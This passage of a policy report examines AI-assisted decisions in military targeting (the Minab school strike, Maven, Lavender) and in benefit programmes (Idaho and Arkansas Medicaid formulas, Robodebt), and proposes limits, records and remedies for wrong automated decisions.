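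At the same accuracy, a force that strikes ten times as many targets hits ten times as many wrong ones. The harm grows even faster if reviewers have less time for each target. The error rate in Iran is unknown. Estimating it would require checking a random sample of the sites, and the Pentagon has published no such check.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The public account of the Minab strike comes mostly from anonymous officials who described an internal Pentagon inquiry to reporters. An officer from outside Centcom led the inquiry and sent Centcom the findings in April, according to Zachary Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, 2026). In October, Hegseth's advisers were planning to withhold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past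 November midterms*. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released it by 27 November.

Anonymous officials may want to steer the blame, towards Hegseth's staff cuts for example, or towards a software supplier. Their claims about who knew what are therefore less certain than the history of the site, which outsiders have checked against satellite images:

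- **2013:** the school building and a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard Corps stand in the same compound.
- **2016:** a fence separates them, and the school has its own entrance.
- **2018:** the school has brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.
- **2019:** an American analyst notices changes at the site and records them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database.
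- **December 2025:** people appear to be playing in the school yard.

Accounts of the analyst's note differ. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that it concerned modifications to the site, while an official told AP that the analyst had identified the building as a school. A note about a new wall would have given a busy planner far less reason to stop than one identifying a school.

The main database still listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility in February 2026. CNN's sources say that both of the Pentagon's target databases, an old one and its planned replacement, displayed warnings that records on Iran were out of date and needed review. Senior commanders approved the targets anyway, for "expediency", according to two of the sources.

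The analysts had a sensible reason for leaving Minab until last. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) explains that they first updated records on mobile and more threatening targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft. A launcher may move within the hour and kill American troops, whereas a naval office will still be there next week. But that was also a good reason to delay the strike on the naval office until somebody had checked it.

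Staff entered the uncorrected record into Maven along with other possible targets, and Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. The officials said some Centcom staff had relied too heavily on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It's not clear why they expected that.

Specialists in civilian harm might also have caught the mistake, but none reviewed the site. Their work includes mapping the civilians around a target and suggesting less dangerous ways to attack it. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team from ten people to one. Commanders had also decided not to involve the team in planning. Review by such a team had become routine but was never mandatory. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* reports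 that Centcom later refilled a handful of the posts.

The cuts also affected the *no-strike list*, the Pentagon's register of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that everyone knew the list was out of date and that the cuts stopped the centre from updating it.

28 February was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m., and teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. According to the officials, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school and its grounds while children were still waiting, though AP could not establish how many weapons struck it.

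### The dead, and the findings of the UN mission

ABC Color lists 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 staff, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. Airwars has identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. An early report by Michigan Public (2026) gave at least 165. CNN and AP both cite Iranian state media, but CNN reports 168 children and 14 adults killed, while AP reports 168 deaths in total. Iran has used the number heavily in propaganda and has published no list of names, so the counts by Airwars and others who identified victims are more reliable.

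President Trump first suggested that Iran was responsible, and in July he told Fox News that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But The New York Times (2026) reported that by 11 March the US military had reached a preliminary finding of American responsibility. Testifying to Congress in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, also linked the damage to an American attack.

In September, a UN Human Rights Council fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that American forces had not done everything feasible to verify the target, and that the failure "went beyond negligence". The United States had not answered the mission's requests for information. A White House spokeswoman replied that the council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to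 Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

Some critics of the strike also reject the mission's reasoning. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026), a post on an international law blog, disputes it, although its author has no doubt that the United States committed war crimes during the conflict. The duty to verify is easier to apply here than the criminal charge, because it doesn't require proof of what any commander was thinking. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had already argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

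### A failure of people and records?

Palantir told the Los Angeles Times that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for finding faults in that data, and that nothing indicates its software was a cause of the strike. People familiar with its contracts agree that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but add that users of such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

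There is a good case that this was a failure of people and databases. The record was wrong years before anyone fed it into Maven. An analyst had noticed the changes, the databases displayed warnings, and commanders went ahead anyway. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list.

Similar errors happened long before Maven. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people, because planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms agency. George Tenet, then head of the CIA, told Congress that the databases meant to prevent such a strike did not show the embassy at its current address, although it had moved there three years earlier. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead.

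This explains where the error came from better than why nobody caught it. Before Maven, a planner who spent hours on a list had some chance of noticing that a file was ten years old. When the work takes minutes, somebody has to schedule that check. Centcom's staff seem to have assumed that the software was doing it. If so, they delegated verification to a tool that nobody had shown could do it, which is over-delegation even if Maven's code worked as intended. Palantir's defence also implies that nobody was responsible for the check, since the company says that finding faulty intelligence was not its job and the staff apparently thought the software was doing it.

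### Which change would have saved the school?

More time would have helped only if someone had spent it looking at the site. The record had been wrong for about a decade, mostly in peacetime, when nobody was in a hurry. In Kabul in August 2021, American drone crews watched a man's car for about eight hours but kept interpreting what they saw as evidence of a bomb plot. The strike that followed killed him and nine other civilians, seven of them children. In Minab, an analyst with a recent commercial image could probably have seen the school's play markings within ten minutes, so a short delay could have been enough if someone had used it to check the site.

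Connecting the databases would have shown the 2019 note to the people who prepared the target. That would probably have been enough if the note identified a school, but if it mentioned only construction work, commanders would have set it aside as they did the other warnings.

Those warnings may have been easy to ignore because so many records carried them that no single one stood out. CNN reported that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets was more than ten years old. A rule that blocked any target with an expired record would have kept the school off the list until someone checked it, even if nobody had ever connected the systems. It would also have removed many real military sites from the first day's attack, which is presumably why commanders ignored the warnings.

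It is harder to judge whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions about Minab, and the officials themselves do not know. Mapping the civilians around a target normally involves looking at who uses the neighbouring buildings, so a proper review would have had a good chance of finding a school with 403 pupils. But the review team had to be large enough. If each target takes an hour and reviewers work ten hours a day, ten people need ten days to review 1,000 targets, and the one person left at Centcom would have needed 100 days.

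A feature that Palantir has added to Maven since the strike might also have helped. It re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work says it has already caught some anomalies, which is encouraging, but this is one unnamed source, and nobody has published how many false alarms the feature raises or how many schools it fails to flag. The feature will be most useful if it can pick out the 20 most doubtful files among 1,000, which a warning about old data cannot do. A commander could still ignore it as easily as the earlier warnings.

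None of these changes would have been certain to work, but requiring someone to look at a recent image before approving a fixed target would probably have saved the school. This was also the easiest change, since it needed no new technology and American forces already had images that showed it was a school.

Since then, Centcom has made the lessons harder to learn. CNN's Cohen reports that it gave only a handful of officers access to the inquiry's interviews, though commanders still bombing Iran could have used them. No one ordered the third stage of damage assessment that usually follows a notable strike, in which analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. An American official said the inquiry replaced that stage, but another source said both could have gone ahead at once.

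### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's war in Gaza provides the other main evidence about AI and the pace of targeting. The Israeli army has publicly confirmed the existence of the Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other structures to attack. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the army, said in 2023 that his forces used to produce about 50 targets in Gaza a year, and that a targeting system introduced for the 2021 war produced 100 a day.

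Lavender reportedly rates people instead of buildings. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham published an investigation in *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site *Local Call*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. The officers said that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. After a manual check of several hundred cases found that 90% had links to Hamas or Islamic Jihad, the army allowed its officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer said that he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mostly to confirm that the target was a man.

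If the 90% accuracy rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were wrongly marked. Checking that a target is male catches the women among them but none of the men, so most errors would have had almost no chance of being caught.

A serious review would have taken the army far more staff time. At 20 seconds a name, ten officers could review 37,000 names in about two and a half eight-hour days. At five minutes a name, which is still very little for a decision to kill someone, they would need about 39 days.

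The 90% figure may overstate how well Lavender identified fighters, because it measures only affiliation. One of Abraham's sources said the developers had trained Lavender on data that included civil defence workers. This is the same wrong-label problem as in the American software that predicted the cost of care when hospitals wanted to find the sickest patients.

The Israeli army denies most of this. It says it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one, that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently examine each target. The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by an officer from the army's signals intelligence unit, who described using data science to find unknown members of a militant group from a list of known ones. He also said people made the final decisions.

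Nobody outside the army has been able to check the error rate, the review times or how many strikes relied on Lavender. The six officers may have described practices that were common in their own units but rare elsewhere. Their account is detailed and fairly consistent, so it deserves to be taken seriously as a description of what some officers did. But the numbers are too uncertain to support a comparison with Iran.

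The error at Minab came from an outdated record about one building. If Abraham's sources are right, Lavender's errors came from how it scored thousands of people, and fresher data would not have fixed them. In both cases, a tool produced targets faster than people could check them, and commanders chose to keep pace with it.

### Limits a commander can set

The Pentagon expects AI to increase the tempo further, according to its targeting doctrine, revised in April, so commanders who want to limit the tempo will probably have to do so themselves. They can limit the age of the evidence, strikes without a fresh look, the number of targets, and strikes without a separate civilian-harm check.

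The age limit should depend on how quickly the target can change and how close civilians are. The numbers below are illustrations, not doctrine.

| Target | Oldest acceptable evidence of how people use it | Last look before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launcher on the move | 10 minutes | Live video |
| Building deep inside a base | 90 days | Image from the past week |
| Building at the edge of a base or near homes | 7 days | Image from the same day |

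The date on a building's file has to be the date of the latest evidence about how the building is used. If the database records only when somebody last edited the file, a clerk who corrects a spelling mistake can make a ten-year-old file look new.

The limit should also block the target instead of just displaying a warning. An officer could override it in an emergency, but would have to sign a written reason for that target. In his September memo on counter-drone weapons, Hegseth asks for an explanation from anyone who says no, but for a strike on a building nobody has looked at in years, it makes more sense to require one from whoever approves it.

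The analyst who takes the fresh look should not know what the database calls the site. If the site is labelled "naval headquarters", most people will see a headquarters. An analyst given only the image and coordinates can write down what the building appears to be, and staff can hold the target if the two descriptions differ. This follows the experiments on automation bias, in which people seemed to resist wrong advice better after committing to their own answer. The analyst should also check public sources, since the school in Minab operated openly. If clouds hide the site and there is no other evidence, staff can hold the target.

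A cap on the number of targets follows from simple arithmetic:

Targets reviewed per day = reviewers × minutes each works ÷ minutes needed per target

If 40 reviewers each work 480 minutes a day and need an hour per target, the cap is 320 targets a day. To prepare 1,000 targets, the commander needs just over three days with those reviewers, or 125 reviewers to finish in one day. If the age limit on evidence is seven days, 40 reviewers can keep at most 2,240 files current, however many the database contains. The time allowed per target should be based on exercises with planted errors. Otherwise, someone under pressure could decide that ten minutes is enough and raise the cap to 1,920 a day.

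Planners will object that a cap gives the enemy time to recover. The objection is serious for missile launchers and aircraft, and a commander can reserve review capacity for them. It is weaker for fixed sites on lists drawn up in advance, because staff can review those before the war starts. If political leaders suddenly ask for 1,000 targets, a commander with a cap can offer 320 checked ones on the first day and explain what it would take to provide the rest. Without a cap, the staff meet the order by checking less, and nobody above them has to decide whether that is acceptable.

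Civilian-harm specialists should not report to the officer whose success depends on the number of strikes. They need the power to put a target on hold, and enough staff to review as many targets as the cap allows. Software can help by checking every proposed target against the no-strike list and public maps, and sending any match to a person. Finding no match should not count as clearance, because the no-strike list was out of date before Minab and a map may omit a small clinic. A match should not automatically rule out a strike either, because a school that an army uses as a base can lose its legal protection, and an enemy would exploit a blanket ban.

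The specialists can also suggest a different time or weapon. A planner who isn't sure what a building near a base is used for could strike it at night, when a school or outpatient clinic is likely to be empty. Waiting until night in Minab would have given up some of the surprise that planners wanted from the first day's attack, but it would have delayed the strike on the Guards' naval offices by less than a day.

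## Assigning responsibility and providing a remedy

However carefully people review a tool's output, some wrong decisions will take effect. Different people or organisations may then have caused the error, be legally liable for it, have to explain it and have to repair the damage. In 2016 Arkansas began using software to set the hours of home help that disabled people got from Medicaid, the state-run health programme for Americans with low incomes. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that the software mishandled cerebral palsy and gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few. Whoever coded the condition wrongly caused the error, but patients had to sue the state agency because it had made the cuts. The nurses who assessed patients had not written the formula, so the explanation had to come from someone who understood it. Only the agency could restore the hours.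 Officials who don't separate these responsibilities may correct the software without making up the care that patients have already lost.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

Some philosophers argue that when a machine is advanced enough, nobody can fairly be blamed for what it does. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argues that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine passes control to the user through a manual that states what the machine will do. For example, the user is responsible if a candle burns down the house, but the maker is responsible if it explodes. A machine that keeps learning after it is sold changes its own rules, so neither the maker nor the user can predict its behaviour. This leaves a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough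 control to be fairly held responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is software that diagnoses lung cancer where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias thinks it would be unjust to blame the programmer for a false alarm if everyone knew the software's limits beforehand. That seems right, but the health officials who put it in the clinic also knew those limits, and they can explain why they thought the software was worth using anyway.

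Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, and asks whom a court should try:

1. Using a weapon is wrong if, typically, nobody can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned of the risk or could not predict the machine's choices.
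3. The commander is not responsible, because the machine chose the target.
4. The machine is not responsible, because punishment requires something that can suffer.
5. Using such a weapon is therefore wrong.

The first premise is attractive. Sparrow argues that we owe it even to our enemies that someone takes responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that war crimes trials would be pointless if no one could be held responsible. The second premise is right as long as the programmers were not negligent, and the fourth is hard to dispute for any weapon now in use.

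The third premise is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that a commander who fires artillery is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because he took that risk when he fired. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets. But the commander still decides whether to send the weapon, where, for how long and how close to civilians. He may know that it attacks the wrong target 2% of the time, even if he cannot predict which target it will attack. If he knows this and still sends it over a town, he is responsible for that choice.

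In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing, such as a general, could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. This would give the general a strong reason to demand good tests. But it also raises Sparrow's worry about fairness, since the general could go to prison for something no test would have revealed. Judging officials on their decision to deploy the machine, and on what they knew or should have found out, avoids that problem.

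If nobody has measured a weapon's error rate, the commander cannot know the odds of an error, but the fault then lies in deploying an untested weapon. In practice, most of the gap in responsibility comes from missing tests and records rather than from the machines' autonomy. The Medicaid formulas in Arkansas and Idaho didn't learn after launch, yet patients still struggled to find anyone who could explain them.

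Sparrow also saw that keeping a person in charge of the final decision does not settle who is responsible. A pilot may fire at an icon that software has wrongly labelled hostile. The pilot made the decision to fire, but the important judgement came earlier, when the software labelled the icon.

### When the operator takes the blame

In such a case, people may also blame the pilot too much. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for an operator who absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. This protects the technology and the people who designed and ran it, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

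Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators switched off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored weeks of trouble with the part that clogged and started the accident. The operators did make mistakes, but Elish objects to accounts that consider only those mistakes.

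A self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors did not charge the company, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. There were some grounds for blaming her, because she had been watching a video on her phone. But Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's own software was driving.

An investigator can test whether blame is fair by asking what the operator could have done with the time, information and authority they had. The Department of Veterans Affairs holds clinicians responsible for checking what its chat tools write. This is unfair if managers have used the time the tools save to schedule more patients, leaving clinicians too little time to check. The same test can also show that senior people deserve blame. A commander who sees a warning that a file is out of date, and has the power to put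 the target on hold, cannot plausibly say he is being blamed for something he could not control.

### Home care in Idaho

About 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho live at home or in the community on a yearly Medicaid budget. *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a decision of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho, describes how the state calculates each person's budget. An assessor visits, fills in a form of about six pages and enters the answers into a program. The program starts from a fixed sum, then adds or subtracts an amount for each answer. For one woman, it started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation. The starting sum had previously been $54,965, according to Courthouse News.

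When the state cut recipients' budgets in 2011, its notices did not explain why. The state called the reasons "trade secrets" and refused to disclose the formula, according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the recipients.

The lawsuit revealed how the state had built the formula. Staff began with 3,512 records, discarded about 1,300 as plainly wrong, and lost most of the rest to mismatched ID numbers and missing data. One record listed a person's budget as $24 million. Staff used the remaining 733 records, about a fifth of the total. The state replied that this was still a statistically significant sample, but its size did not make it representative, and the state's own analyst found that one region was substantially underrepresented.

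State officials estimated that the formula would give 10% to 15% of people, or 360 to 540 people, too small a budget. They never checked the actual number. They also knew that the formula needed recalculating every year, but did not recalculate it. The state had once let staff reconsider budgets, and staff raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered. People with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to ask, so 62% likely overstates the formula's error rate. The state abolished this step even though it was evidently correcting many budgets.

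The remaining appeal process could correct very little. Two programme managers looked at the files and could raise a budget only if the person's health and safety required it. A hearing officer could send a disputed care plan back to the official who had refused it, but could not change the budget.

In March 2016 the judge ruled that the state was arbitrarily depriving people of their benefits, as ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* (2016) reports. The recipients already had the remedy that helped them most, an order to restore their old budgets. The judge had extended that order to everyone on the programme in 2014, restoring about $16 million in assistance, according to Boise State Public Radio's *Judge Halts Idaho Medicaid Cuts After ACLU Lawsuit* (2014).

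Replacing the formula has taken much longer. The state agreed to finish a new system by 2020, and the judge later set a final deadline of 2022, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Medicaid holds online update on assessment tool*. The state planned to launch the system in June 2022, but the recipients' lawyers raised new concerns that spring, according to a document filed with the Idaho Legislature (2026). At one point the state considered an assessment tool whose publisher does not let Medicaid recipients read the manual. A magistrate judge ruled that keeping the manual from them even during appeals "defies logic", the ACLU of Idaho reports. In 2024 the court appointed a special master to speed up the process, but the new system was still not in place in November 2025.

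Meanwhile, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011, according to the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit*. The state therefore bears the expense of the delay. Without the order, recipients would have had reduced care throughout the 14-year dispute.

### Home care in Arkansas

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how much help each person on a benefits programme needed. The state then switched to a formula, and almost half of the people on the programme lost benefits, according to the Eighth Circuit's *Elder v. Gillespie* (2022). In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (Justia, 2017), seven people who sued in state court said that the formula had cut their hours of help by 43% on average.

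Ethel Jacobs, who was 90, sued in federal court. In *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas ruled for her on the notices but for the state on whether the programme had clear enough standards. The judge ordered the state to explain each cut in plain terms, referring to the formula and to the person's own health. The ruling covered more than 7,000 people, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016).

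The state court case concerned a different notice, the public announcement of the new rule. In May 2018 the court barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the formula properly, because the announcement had not described how large a change the rule would make, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Neither court decided that the formula gave people too little care. Recipients won because the state had not told them, or the public, what it was doing. Inadequate notice is much easier to prove than an error rate, but winning on that ground left the state free to try again with proper notice.

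The state could not go back to relying on nurses' judgment either. Federal Medicaid officials told it that they would not approve "a subjective methodology such as professional discretion", according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS told to apply disabled care tool*. Their objection had some merit because formulas are more consistent than people, but an inconsistent nurse is better than a formula that consistently underestimates the needs of people with cerebral palsy.

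In January 2019 Arkansas introduced a second system, which sorts people into tiers based on their answers to a nurse's questions. It classified 30% of the people on the programme as ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the recipients' lawyers. Under Medicaid rules, people who appeal in time keep their benefits until a hearing, but three who did so lost their care for two to three months. The state admitted this and called it a mistake. The recipients blamed computer systems that automatically ended benefits within ten days of a notice, and said that at least 30 other people had also lost care despite appealing in time.

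Restoring care does not compensate people for the months they went without it. KHOZ's *Lawsuit for in home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues* reports that Ginger Elder, one of the three, got her benefits back three days after she sued, but had already spent at least $900 extra on food and medical supplies. States are usually immune from claims for damages in federal court, so the lawyers also sued the officials personally. In 2022 the Eighth Circuit let the case go ahead, and the state settled, agreeing to pay almost $500,000, write clearer notices and improve its appeals process.

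Few people can expect that much. In 2025 the same court threw out a Nebraska woman's claim that the state had ended her Medicaid without proper notice, finding that the state's immunity protected it (Eighth Circuit, 2025). Lawsuits are also expensive. By March 2016 the Idaho recipients' lawyers had billed $400,234 for four years of work, and the judge ordered the state to pay the bill.

An agency can spare people most of this harm by building the remedy into the programme. The notice should explain which answers changed the result, and care should continue during the appeal. The person who hears the appeal needs the power to change the result and order back payment. Medicare's WISeR programme doesn't provide for care to continue during an appeal, since an appeal outside the reviewing company is possible only after the treatment.

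In Australia's Robodebt scheme, the government made citizens prove that its calculations were wrong. From 2015 to 2019, it compared the income people on benefits had reported each fortnight with their yearly income from tax records, divided by 26. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then correctly reported no income while on benefits for the other six, would appear to have hidden A$500 a fortnight. Such people received a debt notice and sometimes needed payslips from years before to disprove it. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was not lawful without new legislation, a problem that better software would not have fixed. According to the judge who approved a settlement in 2021, the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither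 fair nor legal". Each debt was small compared with the cost of a lawyer, which helps explain why the scheme survived for years.

### What the rules require

Several governments now have general rules for such decisions. The table compares four of them.

| | US memorandum M-25-21 | EU AI Act, high-risk rules | EU data protection law, GDPR Article 22 | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
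|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Federal agencies' AI, if its output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety | Listed uses, including eligibility for public benefits and healthcare, and many medical devices | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, made solely by automated means | Federal administrative decisions that software makes or supports |
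| Start | April 2025, with a year to comply | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products | May 2018 | April 2019, revised in June 2025 |
| Testing | Tests before use, an impact assessment and monitoring | The provider tests accuracy and manages risks, and public bodies assess effects on rights | None in this article, but risky processing needs an impact assessment | Tests before use, a published impact assessment and monitoring |
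| Human review | Oversight suited to the risk | Trained people who can override or stop the system | A right to human intervention in most permitted cases | A person makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels |
| Notice | No general duty to tell the person affected | For listed uses, the body tells people that it is using the system | The body discloses automated decisions and the logic behind them | Notice beforehand and an explanation afterwards |
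| Appeal | Human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate | An explanation on request and a complaint to a regulator | A right to contest the decision in most permitted cases | The department tells people how to challenge the decision |
| Defence | Excludes national security systems | Excludes military, defence and national security uses | Excludes national security and other activities outside EU law | Excludes national security systems |

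The American memo is the easiest to set aside. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular use by stating in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the White House budget office, and the agency must publish a summary. Waivers are sensible for emergencies, but the official who grants them works for the agency that wants to use the tool. The memo covers WISeR, because Medicare is federal, but not the state agencies that cut home care in Arkansas and Idaho. It also dropped an earlier requirement to notify people harmed by an AI-assisted decision, although Jacobs won her case because of defective notices.

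Most of the high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act were due to start in August 2026, but a law passed that July postponed them. Until they start, Europeans must rely mainly on Article 22 and national law. Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which leaves room to avoid it through the nominal human approvals that Green criticises. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole by ruling that a German credit agency's score was itself an automated decision if lenders relied heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a hospital that nearly always follows a risk score may already be making automated decisions. The UK relaxed its version of the article in a 2025 law but kept stricter limits for health data.

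Canada's directive deals best with nominal human review, because it covers software that only supports a decision. It also matches safeguards to the harm, so a decision with brief, reversible effects can be fully automated, while one with lasting effects requires a person. But the directive applies only to federal departments, and most Canadians get their healthcare from the provinces.

### Responsibility for a wrong strike

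All four sets of rules exclude most or all military targeting, so the law of war has to govern it instead. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If they doubt whether a school is in military use, they must presume that it is not. The United States has not ratified this treaty, but accepts that its forces must take feasible precautions. What is feasible depends on the time and information available, and a recommendation from software does not excuse a planner who had time to check a recent image but did not.

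*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is poorly suited to wrong recommendations from software, because it requires a crime by a subordinate, and software cannot commit one. Most war crimes also require intent or something close to it, so an analyst who honestly believes an outdated file has usually committed no crime for which the commander could be liable. Prosecutors would do better to examine the commander's own order, for instance whether he approved a target after learning that the tool often recommended schools as targets.

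*State responsibility* avoids most of these difficulties. A state is responsible for what its armed forces do and owes compensation for unlawful attacks, even if nobody can identify the person at fault, so there is no responsibility gap at this level, however autonomous the weapon. But foreign courts usually have to respect a state's immunity. Only states can sue at the International Court of Justice, and both must have accepted its authority, so victims need a government willing to sue for them. Iran sued there after the US warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In 1996, almost eight years after the attack, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims, without admitting liability.

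Armed forces mostly investigate their own mistakes. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers. The Pentagon disciplined nobody for the 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul, after an air force inspector found no violation of law. Both outcomes may have been fair, but the victims' families could not challenge them because they had no right to see the evidence. The Pentagon has kept the finished inquiry into the Minab case from the public.

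The main American law that compensates foreigners for damage by US forces excludes combat, so victims have no claim under it. Commanders can choose to offer condolence payments, but the law limits these to people whom a commander considers friendly to the United States. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for the payments. If a full year's money went to the families of the 157 people killed in Minab whom Airwars has identified, it would come to about $19,000 per death.

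Secrecy weakens each of these remedies. In Idaho, the recipients' lawyers obtained the formula, questioned the analyst and found the discarded records. A family in Minab cannot do any of this, and American courts usually refuse to hear such claims. No one can freeze the result either, as the judge did in Idaho, because people inside a target get no warning. Some secrecy is necessary, since a published target file could reveal sources. A government could still give the whole file to an inspector outside the chain of command and require a public summary by a fixed date. It could also pay families on a set scale once it knows that its weapon killed civilians, without waiting to decide who was to blame.

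### A record of each decision

An inspector or a court can reconstruct a decision only if someone recorded it at the time. The table gives an invented example for each sector.

| What to keep | Cut in home care | Strike on a building |
|---|---|---|
| Data version | The assessment answers and the version of the formula | The target file as it stood that day, with the date of its newest evidence |
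| Output | 21 hours a week, down from 32 | "Military headquarters", recommended for the first day |
| Evidence shown | The pages of the medical record that the reviewer opened | The images and warnings on the officer's screen |
| Reviewer | The caseworker's name and power to change the result | The officer who approved it and the lawyer who advised |
| Time spent | 6 minutes | 40 seconds |
| Reason | "Daughter now cooks and helps with washing" | "Guards in uniform at the door in last week's image" |

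Software can automatically record everything except the reason for a decision. It has to save copies rather than links, because staff may correct a database after they discover an error, and a link would then open the corrected file. With a saved copy of the screen, an investigator could tell whether the officer who approved a target saw a warning or whether the warning only existed elsewhere in the office.

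A long review time does not prove careful work, because the reviewer may have left the case open over lunch. Very short times are more informative. If an officer approved 300 targets at 20 seconds each, it is hard to believe a written statement that he considered all the evidence.

The written reason for a decision should include a fact about the person or building concerned that someone else could check. "Consistent with the tool's assessment" would not count. Writing a reason takes perhaps a minute, which an agency may not want to spend on every routine approval. It should require one for every refusal, cut or strike, and for a random sample of other decisions. When the decision concerns a patient, the same reason can go into the notice sent to them.

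The agency also has to keep the records for years. The EU's AI Act will require bodies that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. That is much too short for cases like these. The Idaho judge examined the formula's data about six years after the state collected it. Patients should be able to get their own record without a lawyer. For strikes, an inspector's office can hold a sealed copy of the record that the command cannot alter.

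A log of this kind contains a lot of detail about the reviewer and almost nothing about managers, so it could make the reviewer even easier to blame. Each record should therefore also link to the decisions to approve the tool, choose the threshold and set the caseload, and name the officials who made them. An investigator who finds that an officer spent 40 seconds on a target can then look up who gave him 700 targets to approve that day.

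## Keeping the ability to suspend or replace a tool

Good records can show why a tool went wrong, but the agency also has to be able to stop using it. This requires *fallback capacity*, which is the staff, skills, data and procedures needed to do the work without the tool. Stopping is easy during a trial, because the people who did the work before are still there and remember how. A few years later they may have retired, so an agency can lose its fallback capacity without deciding to.

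### How a trial becomes permanent

| What changes | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Staff leave | A hospital does not replace a retiring reviewer because the tool covers the work | Count the people who could do a full day's work without the tool tomorrow |
| Skills fade | Junior doctors have never read a scan without software | Twice a year, give staff closed cases without the tool and compare their scores with earlier ones |
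| Data move into the supplier's format | Staff corrections exist only inside the supplier's software | Ask for an export of last month's cases and have another team try to use it |
| Budgets assume the savings | A ministry cuts the review budget in the year of launch | Ask the finance office what six months without the tool would cost |
| Other systems rely on the output | A rota program uses patients' risk scores to assign nurses | Announce a one-hour shutdown at a quiet time and see who complains |

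A military headquarters should try the shutdown in an exercise. An agency can most easily prevent the data problem in the contract. A new clause for American federal purchases of language models has given the government broad rights over its own data since October, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026). Those rights help little if no other software can read the files, so an agency should test the data export before it signs.

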